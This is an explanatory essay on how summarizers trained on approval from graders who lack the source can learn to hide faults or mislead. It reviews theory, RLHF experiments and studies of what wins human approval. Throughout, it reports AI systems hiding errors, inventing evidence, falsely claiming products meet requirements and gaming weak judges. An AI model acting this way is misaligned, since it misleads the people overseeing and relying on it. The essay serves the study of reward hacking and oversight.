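In the test log case, the installing agent caused the failure, so the grader is right to mark it down. The summarizer only reports a failure that happened elsewhere, so a reviewer who marks down a candid fault report is penalizing the summarizer for something it didn't cause. If the same agent does the work and writes the summary, as coding agents do, a grader has good reason to want a better outcome but can end up rewarding a summary that makes the outcome sound better than it was.

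### Ambiguity when the grader's beliefs are known

If the company knew exactly what a grader believes on reading "no problems", it could try to correct for what the grader could not see by interpreting the approval as a verdict on that belief. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea for graders who think in terms of a few broad features. But even perfect knowledge of a grader's beliefs may not be enough to recover what the grader wants.

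Suppose a reviewer believes that 10% of "no problems" summaries are false. If the reviewer values a true one at 1 and a false one at −2, the sentence is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. A second reviewer with the same belief who valued true reassurances at 0.5 and false ones at 2.5 would also get 0.7 and give the same verdict on every comparison, so we can't tell from the labels whether a reviewer hates false reassurance or prefers it to the truth.

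Lang and colleagues characterized this ambiguity exactly. The grader's comparisons determine the return except for an added constant and any change in the values that cancels out in the grader's expectations for every possible observation. The change must also be one that a reward on individual states could produce. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log with or without error suppression, so the grader's choices determine only a weighted average of the values of those two outcomes. A learning system could assign a very high value to success with suppression and a correspondingly low value to success without it, and the policy it trained would then suppress errors.

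Emmons explained to Filan that the ambiguity can disappear if the grader's observations vary enough. Suppose the grader can see that the agent attempted an installation but not whether it succeeded, and thinks 10% of attempts fail. Approval of an attempt then reflects a mixture of 90% success and 10% failure, while approval of doing nothing reflects neither. If the grader judges enough different mixtures, the system can solve for the value of each outcome, much like solving simultaneous equations. But if two outcomes always appear in the same proportions, the system can't determine their separate values, however many comparisons the grader makes.

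Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed. It produced the best policy in three, but in the fourth the agent kept hiding errors because of the remaining ambiguity. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, since the theory predicted ambiguity there too.

A false report of "no problems" uses the same words as a true one, so a grader who sees only the summary always judges them together. If we know the grader's beliefs, we can tell how much the grader values true and false reports taken together, but we need other information to tell them apart.

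### Rewards that omit part of what matters

Theorem 4.5 does not show how bad the policy that looks best can get, but an earlier result does, under stronger assumptions. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a set of attributes, and a person wants more of each. A robot's reward counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually requires less of another.

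In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a robot's optimization settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its lowest possible value there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it further to gain something the reward includes. They note that this is unsurprising and need not be harmful, since the minimum may be tolerable.

The second theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. It applies when changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for any level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is closed and bounded.) In such a world, a robot optimizing any fixed reward eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without this condition on the world,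 there is at least one incomplete reward for which harm is not guaranteed.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but reward it only for the first two. Total utility rises, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same happens whichever two attributes they reward.

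A grader who sees only the summary can reward fluency, confidence and apparent completeness, but has only indirect evidence about accuracy and coverage. Approval is therefore close to a reward that omits accuracy and coverage. The analogy with the theorem works best where these compete with the qualities the grader can see, as when a sentence about a failed backup takes the place of something more pleasant in a one-paragraph summary. Where an accurate sentence reads as well as a false one, the theorem gives no reason to expect accuracy to decline. The theorem's unlimited losses are also an idealization, since a single summary can do only limited harm.

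Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can avoid the loss by checking the state of the world at regular intervals and changing the reward to count whatever matters most at that point. Their guarantee requires that the robot not waste resources or move too fast between checks. The person must also see the attributes the reward has left out, so the reviewer would have to open the log.

### Would a sceptical grader solve the problem?

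This problem may seem to depend on gullible graders. A reviewer who knows that approval is the training signal has a reason to distrust reassuring summaries, and could give them lower scores until lying no longer improved a summary's score.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the grader knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about probabilities, every policy's average observation return equals its average true return, because errors in individual cases cancel out. In the test-log example, this ideal grader would know that the constant reassurer is wrong on 30% of nights and would value each "no problems" at 0.1, its average worth. The same grader would give an honest summarizer 1 for every summary, so the honest summarizer would score higher.

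Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. They say that such a grader could give correct feedback without observing anything, by working out what the policy achieves on average. The reviewer would need to know how often the summarizer lies, and the natural way to find out is to compare summaries with logs. The reviewer's trust would also have to change whenever the policy did, but a reward model fitted to last month's verdicts still reflects how much the reviewer trusted the summarizer then.

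A reviewer who partly corrects for false reassurance limits the damage but doesn't end it. Suppose the reviewer somehow learns the current rate of false reassurance and marks "no problems" at its average worth, but still gives fault reports 0.6. When the summarizer reassures falsely on 10% of fault nights, about 4% of its reassurances are false and the mark is 0.88. A false reassurance still scores higher than a fault report, so training makes it more common. The two marks become equal only when the summarizer reassures falsely on about 36% of fault nights. If the company keeps collecting new verdicts and ignores the KL penalty, the rate should settle near there, and the average worth of a summary should fall from 0.91 to about 0.68.

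Emmons and Filan discussed how the grader's belief about a system affects what kind of system training produces. If the grader thinks there is an 80% chance that the system is deceptive, training produces a system that spends its effort proving that it isn't. If the grader thinks the chance is 1%, training produces a deceptive system. The grader is right only if its belief leads to a system that matches that belief. Emmons added that even a perfectly calibrated grader may lack evidence, as when a robot works in a room with no camera.

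In some situations, ordinary RLHF fails to select the best policy however much the grader trusts silence. In a second example from Lang and colleagues, the agent is asked to install Python and then NumPy, an add-on that by default leaves no message when it installs successfully. Suppose half of all attempts succeed and a long log lowers the grader's score by 1 point. If the grader thinks silence means success with a probability above 30%, the agent skips NumPy and gets credit for the silence. Below 30%, the agent installs NumPy with a long log that the grader doesn't want. The best policy is to install NumPy quietly, which RLHF doesn't select in either case.

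#### The disclosure argument

Economists have a stronger argument for scepticism that does not require the reader to know the policy. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may be vague but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude the box is empty. A seller who expects this reasoning does best to state the exact number.

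*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. In every equilibrium in which the buyer takes reports seriously, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase. He can always reveal everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer expecting less than the true quality. The buyer's expectations are also correct on average, so they could exceed the true quality in some cases only if they fell short in others. Since they never fall short, they must match the true quality in every case.

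The argument also applies to omissions. If the reviewer expects every summary to mention the backup, they will read a summary that leaves it out as a report that the backup failed. A summarizer trained on that reviewer's approval would therefore gain nothing by omitting the backup.

But summaries are short, and Milgrom shows that when the buyer can take in only k pieces of data out of a larger number, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favorable. The buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported, so the buyer is not fooled but never learns the details. Under this rule, a failed backup would be the last of several hundred results to be included in a one-paragraph summary. The reviewer could rightly suspect that something had gone wrong without knowing what.

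Both proofs also require that statements be true. Milgrom's salesman cannot misreport, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law forbids false advertising. Milgrom also assumes that the buyer can verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", which he describes as an extreme form of the idea. Grossman relies on guarantees, such as a diamond seller's written promise to take the stone back if an independent party finds that it weighs less than stated. Buyers would treat a statement without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. Grossman contrasts statements that can be guaranteed with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is easy to make and hard to check.

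A summarizer's "no problems" is like the doctor's claim as long as nobody opens the log. A truthful summarizer and an untruthful one can write it equally easily, so the reviewer can't tell from the words which one wrote them. The claim could be checked against the log, and spot checks with a penalty for falsehood could act as a guarantee, but the reviewer would then no longer be grading from the summary alone.

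#### Too much suspicion

Suppose the reviewer goes further and gives "no problems" a score of 0.5, while a fault report still gets 0.6. Reporting a real fault now scores higher than hiding it. But on the 70% of nights without a fault, inventing one scores 0.1 higher than telling the truth. By the earlier formula with a β of 0.05, a model that invents faults on 10% of clean nights before training would invent them on 45% afterward. An honest summarizer would get an average approval of 0.53, and one that reported a fault every night would get 0.60. The invented faults would probably be small, such as a slow test or an unexplained warning, since a serious one might prompt somebody to open the log.

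If the two marks are exactly equal, either lie earns the same reward as the truth, so training leaves the summarizer as honest or dishonest as it was at the start.

The reviewer can't fix this by choosing the marks more cleverly. If the reward depends only on the text, the same text earns the highest reward every night, whatever the log contains. Lang and colleagues give an example with three outcomes in which no pattern of choices by the grader leads to the best policy. Two of the outcomes look identical, and trying for the better one carries a small risk of ending in the third, which looks different. If the grader prefers the appearance shared by the first two, RLHF selects the worse of them, because it achieves that appearance without the risk. If the grader prefers the appearance of the third, RLHF selects the third.

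## What happened in training runs whose graders lacked the source?

The theory describes where training would end up if it fully maximized approval from a poorly informed grader. Experiments are needed to show how far real runs go in that direction, and two projects with language models come close to testing this. In OpenAI's 2021 work on books, labelers judged the higher-level summaries without opening the book. In a 2024 study of questions about long stories, the reward models never received the stories. Neither project matches the test log example, because the model in training also lacked much of the source, and a summarizer that hasn't seen the failed backup can't conceal it, though it can be wrong about it.

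### Books summarized from summaries

Wu and colleagues asked people who had read the books to score the finished summaries from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%. Human-written summaries sometimes got the same scores but scored significantly higher on average.

One published sample, with an overall score of 2, summarizes a novel in which a girl named Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In the model's version, the crash kills her best friend, Mo, who later appears at a wedding. The book's readers gave the summary 1.5 for accuracy. Someone who had not read the novel might find the wedding odd, but could not know that the wrong girl had died. Such mistakes were common, and the labelers' main complaint was that the model confused characters and attributed actions to the wrong ones.

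Such errors build up from level to level, and a typical book needed four levels of summaries. If each level hypothetically preserved a given fact 95% of the time, the fact would reach the final summary intact about 81% of the time.

The false marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* first appeared at the lowest level, where the labelers did have the passage, and the model could have made that guess without being rewarded for pleasing anyone. But once the proposal was in a lower-level summary, a higher-level summary that corrected it to a dance would have counted as inaccurate under the grading rules.

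Labelers usually did all the tasks for a book's opening passages in one sitting, so they knew more of the story than the model did. That could have helped them catch a false proposal. Wu and colleagues later decided this arrangement was a mistake, because it complicated their software and gave the labelers and the model slightly different tasks.

### Compounding error or a pull toward approval?

The results mostly don't fit the idea that training taught the summarizer to please labelers at the expense of the truth. If it had, labelers' ratings would have kept rising while people who had read the books saw no improvement. At the largest model size, 175 billion parameters, models trained on labelers' comparisons got significantly higher scores from book readers than models that only imitated human-written summaries. The comparisons may not explain the whole difference, since the models trained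 on them had also received more training data.

Wu and colleagues trained some models on tasks from every level of the tree and others only on the "first subtree", meaning the opening 10 to 13 passages of a book and the one summary built from them. People who had read the books rated the two groups' summaries about equally. The extra labels from higher levels, made by people who could not see the book, brought no measurable benefit.

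The final 175-billion-parameter model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Labelers gave it lower scores at every level, and the researchers knew about the decline before the final evaluation by book readers. The decline therefore doesn't match the harm the theory predicts, since a summarizer that had learned to fool its labelers would have received higher scores from them.

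Wu and colleagues never found out why the model got worse. They list poorly tuned settings, a bad choice of training tasks, a bug, chance and noisy labels as possible causes. Noisy labels are the most relevant here. Labelers had only the input summaries in place of the book, and they agreed with one another less often when they found those summaries less coherent. Inconsistent labels weaken training, but they don't push it toward any particular falsehood.

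One result might be a faint sign that training favored approval over quality. The best full-tree model did better than the best first-subtree model on higher-level tasks, where labelers saw only summaries, and worse on lower-level ones, yet book readers rated the two about equally. Approval at the higher levels may have drifted away from quality, or better work at those levels may simply have made up for worse work at the lower ones. Only about a third of the reinforcement learning tasks came from the lowest level, although the great majority of the summaries needed for a real book are at that level.

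At one point the model also strongly favored summaries that began with a character's name and the word "reflects". Wu and colleagues attributed this to reinforcement learning reducing the variety of the output, and they began each later round from a model trained only by imitation. The reward model presumably scored the phrase highly, but it is unclear whether the labelers liked it.

Concealment was unlikely in any case. Labelers could judge the book as a whole only from summaries, but at each step they could read everything the model was summarizing, and no reward passed from one level to another, so the model had nothing to gain by hiding bad news. If labelers had been able to consult the book, as Wu and colleagues would have liked, the top-level reward would have reflected the quality of the book summary and not just of the last step.

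### Persuasive answers about long stories

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. They used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. The model received a question and two possible answers, chose one and wrote an argument for it. Like a summary, the argument tells people about a long text they have no time to read, though the task is not summarization.

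Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, first learned to imitate 531 examples of answers with arguments. The researchers then trained it with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI had used for its summarizers, in two runs with different reward models. One reward model had learned from 8,525 human verdicts on answers and arguments, taken from an earlier study of debate between AI models. The other had learned from 38,716 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' replies to the same prompt.

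To measure the effect on people, Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each evaluator saw the question, the two options, the passage, and the model's answer and argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read the whole passage, so the evaluators could only skim or search it. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. They did not know whether the answer came from the model before or after training.

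| Result | Reward model trained on verdicts about answers | Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| Change in approval after training | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |

Correctness barely changed in either run. After the model was trained, the evaluators in the first run were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase reflects how the model presented its wrong answers, not a change in which questions it got wrong.

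Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible evaluators or a lack of effort could explain the result. Error rates rose for 71% of the evaluators in the first run and 76% in the second, and evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after training.

In one example, the trained model gave a wrong answer to a question about open-access journals and supported it with invented evidence, including figures for how many billions of dollars open access would add to the British and American economies each year. The evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the figures. Before training, the model also invented evidence, but evaluators sometimes found it irrelevant or nonsensical.

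As a control, the researchers trained another model with a reward that depended only on whether its answer was correct. It became more accurate, and evaluators' acceptance of its wrong answers rose much less. Its arguments were generally unconvincing, so evaluators often chose "unsure". This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong answers persuasive.

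A parallel experiment on programming problems gave similar results. Approval rose 14.3 points, and acceptance of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The reward depended only on passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The evaluators could read and run the whole program but had just ten minutes, so the experiment tested hurried checking rather than checking without the source.

On stories, training raised approval by making people overestimate wrong answers more than before. At face value, this looks like deceptive inflation, but a later examination of the code showed that neither the model nor its reward models had worked under the conditions most readers would have assumed.

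### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the Chatbot Arena version of the experiment with the original code. Their first run reproduced the basic pattern of rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. But each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

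Chandna and colleagues traced this to the training inputs. The software had cut each story to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story and scored each answer using only the question, the two options and the argument.

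The model saw so little of the story that it couldn't do much better than guess an answer letter and argue for it well. The reward models could score how plausible an argument sounded but not whether the story supported it, so approval was likely to rise without correctness rising too.

Chandna and colleagues note that the original paper never discusses these conditions. One of its tables lists the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of it. A reader could easily take both omissions for shorthand.

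Chandna and colleagues treat withholding the story from the reward model as a bug, as it normally would be in a pipeline meant to produce correct answers. But a company trains its summarizer in much the same way if its reviewers never open the log. The shortened stories are a more serious problem for the comparison, because the company's summarizer can read the whole log. Wen and colleagues' model usually could not have given an informed answer even if honesty had earned the highest reward.

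#### Restoring the stories

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full stories to both the model in training and the reward model. They had to switch to a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, because Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens. They also rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering and the reward model's instructions resembled those in the earlier debate study.

Accuracy now rose along with reward. Chandna and colleagues report that it went from 49% before training to 72% after, while final accuracy in the original experiment was about 50%. But their training curves show a rise from 36% to 70%. Guessing between two options should give about 50%, so the 36% probably means that some early responses contained no usable answer.

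In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but again withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it for the model in training. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as it had in the original setup.

The large gap between these two runs shows that access to the full story mattered a great deal. It does not show which model needed the story, because the trained model and the reward model both had it in one run and both lacked it in the other. If the story had been withheld from the reward model alone, the trained model might have learned to answer correctly, provided that correct arguments are easier to make convincing. It might also have learned to ignore the story whenever a false argument sounded better.

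Chandna and colleagues' results don't support their claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward exploitation in the original simulation. When they withheld the information again, accuracy did not fall, so the older model or the older prompts must also have contributed to the original decline. They did not test those two changes separately.

It is also only weakly reassuring that accuracy didn't decline. A model that guesses between two options already scores near 50% and would have to prefer wrong answers to fall much below that. Wen and colleagues mainly found that people accepted more wrong answers, which can happen while accuracy stays flat. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the model in their last run had become more persuasive.

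The new prompts make that run even harder to interpret. Both models were told that an outside checker would mark every quotation as verified or unverified against the story. If the checker was working in that run, the reward model still had some information about what the story contained, even though the story itself was withheld.

The replication covered only one of the three original settings, the one with Chatbot Arena votes as the reward. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and the team had a small academic budget. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead, but they think the reported effects are probably much too large.

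#### The original authors' reply

The original authors told Chandna and colleagues that they had made the reward models flawed by design, to imitate people who can't check a long article in the time they have. They pointed out that judges in earlier debate experiments had not seen the full stories either. They had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, the reward models differed enough from the human evaluators that the effect on people still counted as unintended. They also said that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

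Their defense of the reward models is reasonable, although the comparison with debate judges is limited. As Chandna and colleagues point out, those judges had help that the reward models lacked, such as a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine. The defense of the shortened stories is weaker. Reviewers may well lack the time to read, but that doesn't justify withholding text from the model that has to answer questions about it. In the control run, a model rewarded only for correct answers became more accurate, even though most of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The wording of the options may have given it some clues.

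The human results hold whatever the setup is called. A model trained against judges that could not see the story learned to write arguments that also misled people who could see it but had only three minutes. A summarizer trained by reviewers who never open the log might likewise mislead a colleague who opens it briefly. But the effect was measured in a model that usually had no way of knowing the right answer, so its size is little guide to how large the effect would be in a model that can know it.

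### A chatbot with information its raters lacked

The best available evidence about models with information their graders lack comes from shopping advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to help simulated customers choose among three products. The chatbot could always see a table of each product's price and eight features, such as a television's resolution. The customer had only the chatbot's description of the table.

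Llama-3.1-70B, a larger language model, played the customers and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each type of advice. Under ordinary RLHF, it gave its preference before seeing whether the purchase had worked out. Under reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the method the paper is named after, it first saw the simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer wanted.

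Liang and colleagues measured the true value of the advice separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed to meet the customer's stated requirement scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If two televisions met the requirement, at $400 and $500, buying the cheaper one would score 1 and buying the other 0.8.

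When a Llama-2-7B chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the true score fell sharply and eventually became negative, meaning that customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. In one example, a customer wanted 8K resolution, which none of the products had. The chatbot said that two of them did, while the version trained with hindsight said that none did. Training with hindsight also raised satisfaction, and it raised the average true score above zero.

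The researchers saw a similar pattern when they trained Llama-3-8B to recommend restaurants and university courses. The problem also spread to other tasks. Chatbots trained on immediate ratings of shopping conversations alone did worse than the original model on tests of general truthfulness.

This experiment is much more like the test log than either of the earlier projects. The chatbot had accurate information and could have passed it on, but its graders could not see it and rewarded the chatbot for misrepresenting the products. The hindsight runs serve as a control. The chatbot still had the table and learned from preferences, but honesty became the better strategy once graders knew how the purchases had turned out.

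The experiment is limited evidence about summarizers. A table of eight features is much easier to report than a log of several thousand lines, and optimism helps a chatbot's advice more than it helps a neutral account. The graders in the control learned the outcome but never saw the table, much as a reviewer might learn a month later that the backup would not restore. The training graders were also simulated, so the strength of the effect depends on how readily one language model accepted another's claims. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study in which people who used the chatbot trained with hindsight had better outcomes and were more satisfied, but the training feedback did not come from people.

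### Weak judges with full access

Newer experiments have produced the same split between reward and accuracy without hiding anything from the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve difficult math problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. The judge saw the whole problem and solution but did not have the right answer, and it could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own.

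The solver's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 73% and then declined, while the reward it got from the judge kept rising. Training on the correct answers instead reached 77%. The judge also became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones as the solver adapted to it. Kenton and colleagues note that without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training. They say this problem affects tasks such as summarizing long documents and coding agents' work.

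The judges in this experiment failed because they were not capable enough. A more capable judge with the same access might have caught the mistakes, but greater ability would not help in the same way if the grader saw only the summary.

Repeated runs can also differ widely. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes five training runs on grade-school mathematics problems, in which Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model, served as both solver and judge. The judge had no reference answers. In three runs, the share of answers it approved rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no significant change in correctness, and the share of wrong answers it approved rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two runs, approval was not inflated. Someone who had done only one of those two runs could have concluded that there was no problem. Chandna and colleagues ran each of their variants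 only once, so their results are weak evidence.

### The experiment that is still missing

No published training run appears to directly test the central claim about this kind of training. A direct test would need a summarizer that reads the whole source, one group of graders who see only its summaries, and a second group who also read the source. Some debate experiments come close because their judges see none of the text, as in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025). But in those experiments, a second debater who has read the text argues the other side.

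| Training run | What the model in training saw | What the training grader saw |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, higher levels | Lower-level summaries | The same summaries |
| Wen and colleagues, stories | The opening of the story | No story, only the question, options and argument |
| Chandna and colleagues, restored stories | The full story | The full story |
| Liang and colleagues, immediate ratings | The full product table | The conversation only |
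| Kenton and colleagues, without debate | The full problem | The full problem and the solution |
| The missing experiment | The full source | The summary only |

OpenAI's 2020 work on Reddit posts came close to collecting the necessary labels. Its labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the post. If they had also chosen the better summary both before and after reading, each pair would have had two choices from the same person, one without the source and one with it. Researchers could fit a reward model to each set of choices, then train two copies of the same summarizer, one on each reward model, with the same KL penalty.

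People with plenty of time to read the posts would then rate both summarizers at several stages of training. The theory predicts that the summarizer trained on first impressions would keep gaining approval from people who had not read the post, while careful readers found more errors and omissions. If the two summarizers were equally faithful, missing sources would be a smaller problem than the theory suggests, at least for short and ordinary texts.

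Reddit posts may be too easy a test, because most contain nothing that a summarizer would be rewarded for hiding. Test logs would be better. Researchers could plant a known fault in some of them and count how often each summarizer left it out, which would measure omission exactly without anyone having to read thousands of lines. They would also need to repeat the training several times, given how much the five runs on grade-school mathematics differed.

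## Which features of a text win approval when nobody checks it?

Even without the source, a grader can see how long a summary is and how confident it sounds. Studies of how people rate text show which of these features raise approval, although in most of the studies people could somehow check what they read.

### The same summaries with and without the source

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) collected ratings of the same summaries from people who had the source and people who did not. Twelve systems each summarized the same 100 news articles. In one task, paid workers saw only the summaries, imagined that each one condensed a longer article, and rated how good it seemed. In another, workers from the same pool also had the article and rated how well each summary captured its key points. Three workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 in each task.

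The two tasks ranked the systems almost identically. The systems' average scores with and without the article had a correlation of 0.926, where 1 would be a perfect match. Among individual summaries of the same article, the correlation was 0.526. That lower figure may reflect only disagreement among the workers. By a rough calculation from their reported agreement, two sets of ratings this noisy would correlate at about 0.53 even if they measured the same thing.

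Liu and colleagues also looked at four workers who had each rated about 20 articles. On average, these workers' scores with the article correlated at 0.404 with their own scores without it, but at only 0.188 with other workers' scores with the article. Their scores therefore matched their own taste in summaries more closely than the judgment of other people who had the same article.

These results don't show that people can spot errors without the source. Neither question was about accuracy, and a worker could have answered the second after barely glancing at the article. More likely, having the article changed the workers' judgments very little. No published study appears to have compared people's faithfulness ratings of the same summaries with and without the source.

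### Confidence

In the clearest experiment on tone, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. They instructed the models to sound cautious and uncertain in some outputs, and authoritative and persuasive in others. Crowdworkers who could not see these instructions marked the errors in each text, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves.

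| Tone | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by researchers | Departures from the prompt marked by crowdworkers | Departures from the prompt marked by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The percentages are shares of texts, excluding those in which the model refused to answer. The researchers found the most errors in the assertive texts, where crowdworkers marked the fewest. Crowdworkers reported factual errors 57% as often as the researchers did in cautious texts, but only 9% as often in assertive ones.

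For a news summary, the crowdworkers had the whole article in the prompt, and their instructions were to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. A reviewer without the source would have even less evidence to weigh against a confident tone.

Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their labels were not strictly unbiased. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, but this may be partly because good answers sound assertive. In a separate test, refusing a reasonable request lowered a text's overall score more than any other kind of error, and much more than factual errors or departures from the prompt.

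Displaying uncertainty can also reduce trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a randomized experiment in which 4,927 people in the United States read AI-generated search answers on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Some saw colored highlighting that showed how confident the system was in each passage. The highlighting reduced trust whether it showed high or low confidence. If reviewers react the same way, a summarizer that marks the parts of a log it could not interpret will earn less approval than one that leaves them unmarked.

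### Length

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 29,347 responses from 21 language models, which 1,396 people rated in late 2023. Up to four models answered each person's opening prompt, and the person scored every answer from 1 to 100. Of the twelve text features measured, length had the strongest association with the score. An answer one standard deviation longer than another answer to the same prompt scored 5.56 points higher, after adjustment for the other features, the model that wrote it and its position on the screen. Later in the conversations, when people compared two answers from the same model, the difference was 1.84 points.

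Some of this preference is reasonable. Half of the answers had 57 words or fewer, so many people may have wanted more information. Longer news summaries in Liu and colleagues' study also tended to contain more information. The system with the longest summaries, averaging 78 words, included 44% of the facts in the human-written reference summaries, compared with 36% for the system with the shortest, which averaged 56 words.

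Length also affects how accurate a text seems. Chen and colleagues found that people perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, although the study didn't measure whether the answers were true. In Liu and colleagues' study, access to the source didn't weaken the preference for longer summaries. The correlation between a system's average length and its average score was 0.833 when workers had only the summaries and 0.875 when they also had the article.

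### Fluency

There is less direct evidence about fluency, because researchers have seldom varied it alone. Liu and colleagues' data allow a useful comparison of GPT-3 with BART, an older model trained specifically to summarize. Both models' summaries averaged 69.5 words. Workers without the article rated GPT-3 3.72 and BART 3.58, although GPT-3's summaries contained 27% of the facts in the reference summaries and BART's contained 37%. With the article, GPT-3's lead widened slightly, to 3.76 against 3.52. Smoother prose is a plausible reason, but GPT-3's summaries may also have included facts that the workers found more useful than those in the references.

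Compared with human writers, newer models still do better on coherence than on informativeness or faithfulness. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, evaluators who had the source scored each quality separately. For coherence, they scored summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 above human-written ones, by 0.13 to 0.25 points on a five-point scale. For informativeness and faithfulness, they scored all five models in the study below human writers, by 0.17 to 0.51 points. Overall, they ranked the human summary above any given model's between 66% and 90% of the time. A reviewer who saw only the summary would miss most of the models' disadvantages.

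Training on reviewers' approval may no longer make summaries much more fluent. Crowdworkers already found fluency errors in only about 1% of outputs from the 2023 models that Hosking and colleagues tested. Clumsy sentences in a careless human summary may make a reader suspicious, but a language model's mistakes usually appear in fluent prose.

### Citations

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where people asked questions of two anonymous AI systems with web search and voted for the better answer. In seven weeks they collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes. They used the same kind of formula that reward models use to estimate how differences between two answers changed the odds of winning.

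The study's coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so a one-unit lead on its normalized scale would raise a text's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 55%. The coefficient for length was 0.334, which would raise the chance to 58%. When people were only looking up a fact, the length coefficient fell to 0.156, which would give a 54% chance.

For about 800 of the conversations, the researchers had a language model read the cited web pages and check whether each page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so either would raise an even chance of winning to about 57%. Some irrelevant citations led to pages on loosely related subjects, and others were attached to inferences that departed subtly from what the page said. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, but this doesn't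 establish that voters noticed the contradictions.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer with many irrelevant citations might have won because of something else that voters liked. Li and Aral avoided this problem by running a randomized experiment. They found that adding references to an AI answer increased trust just as much when the references were broken or invented as when they were valid.

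In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and attached no citations, one or five to the answers. Some participants got relevant web pages, while others got pages taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations increased trust no more than one did.

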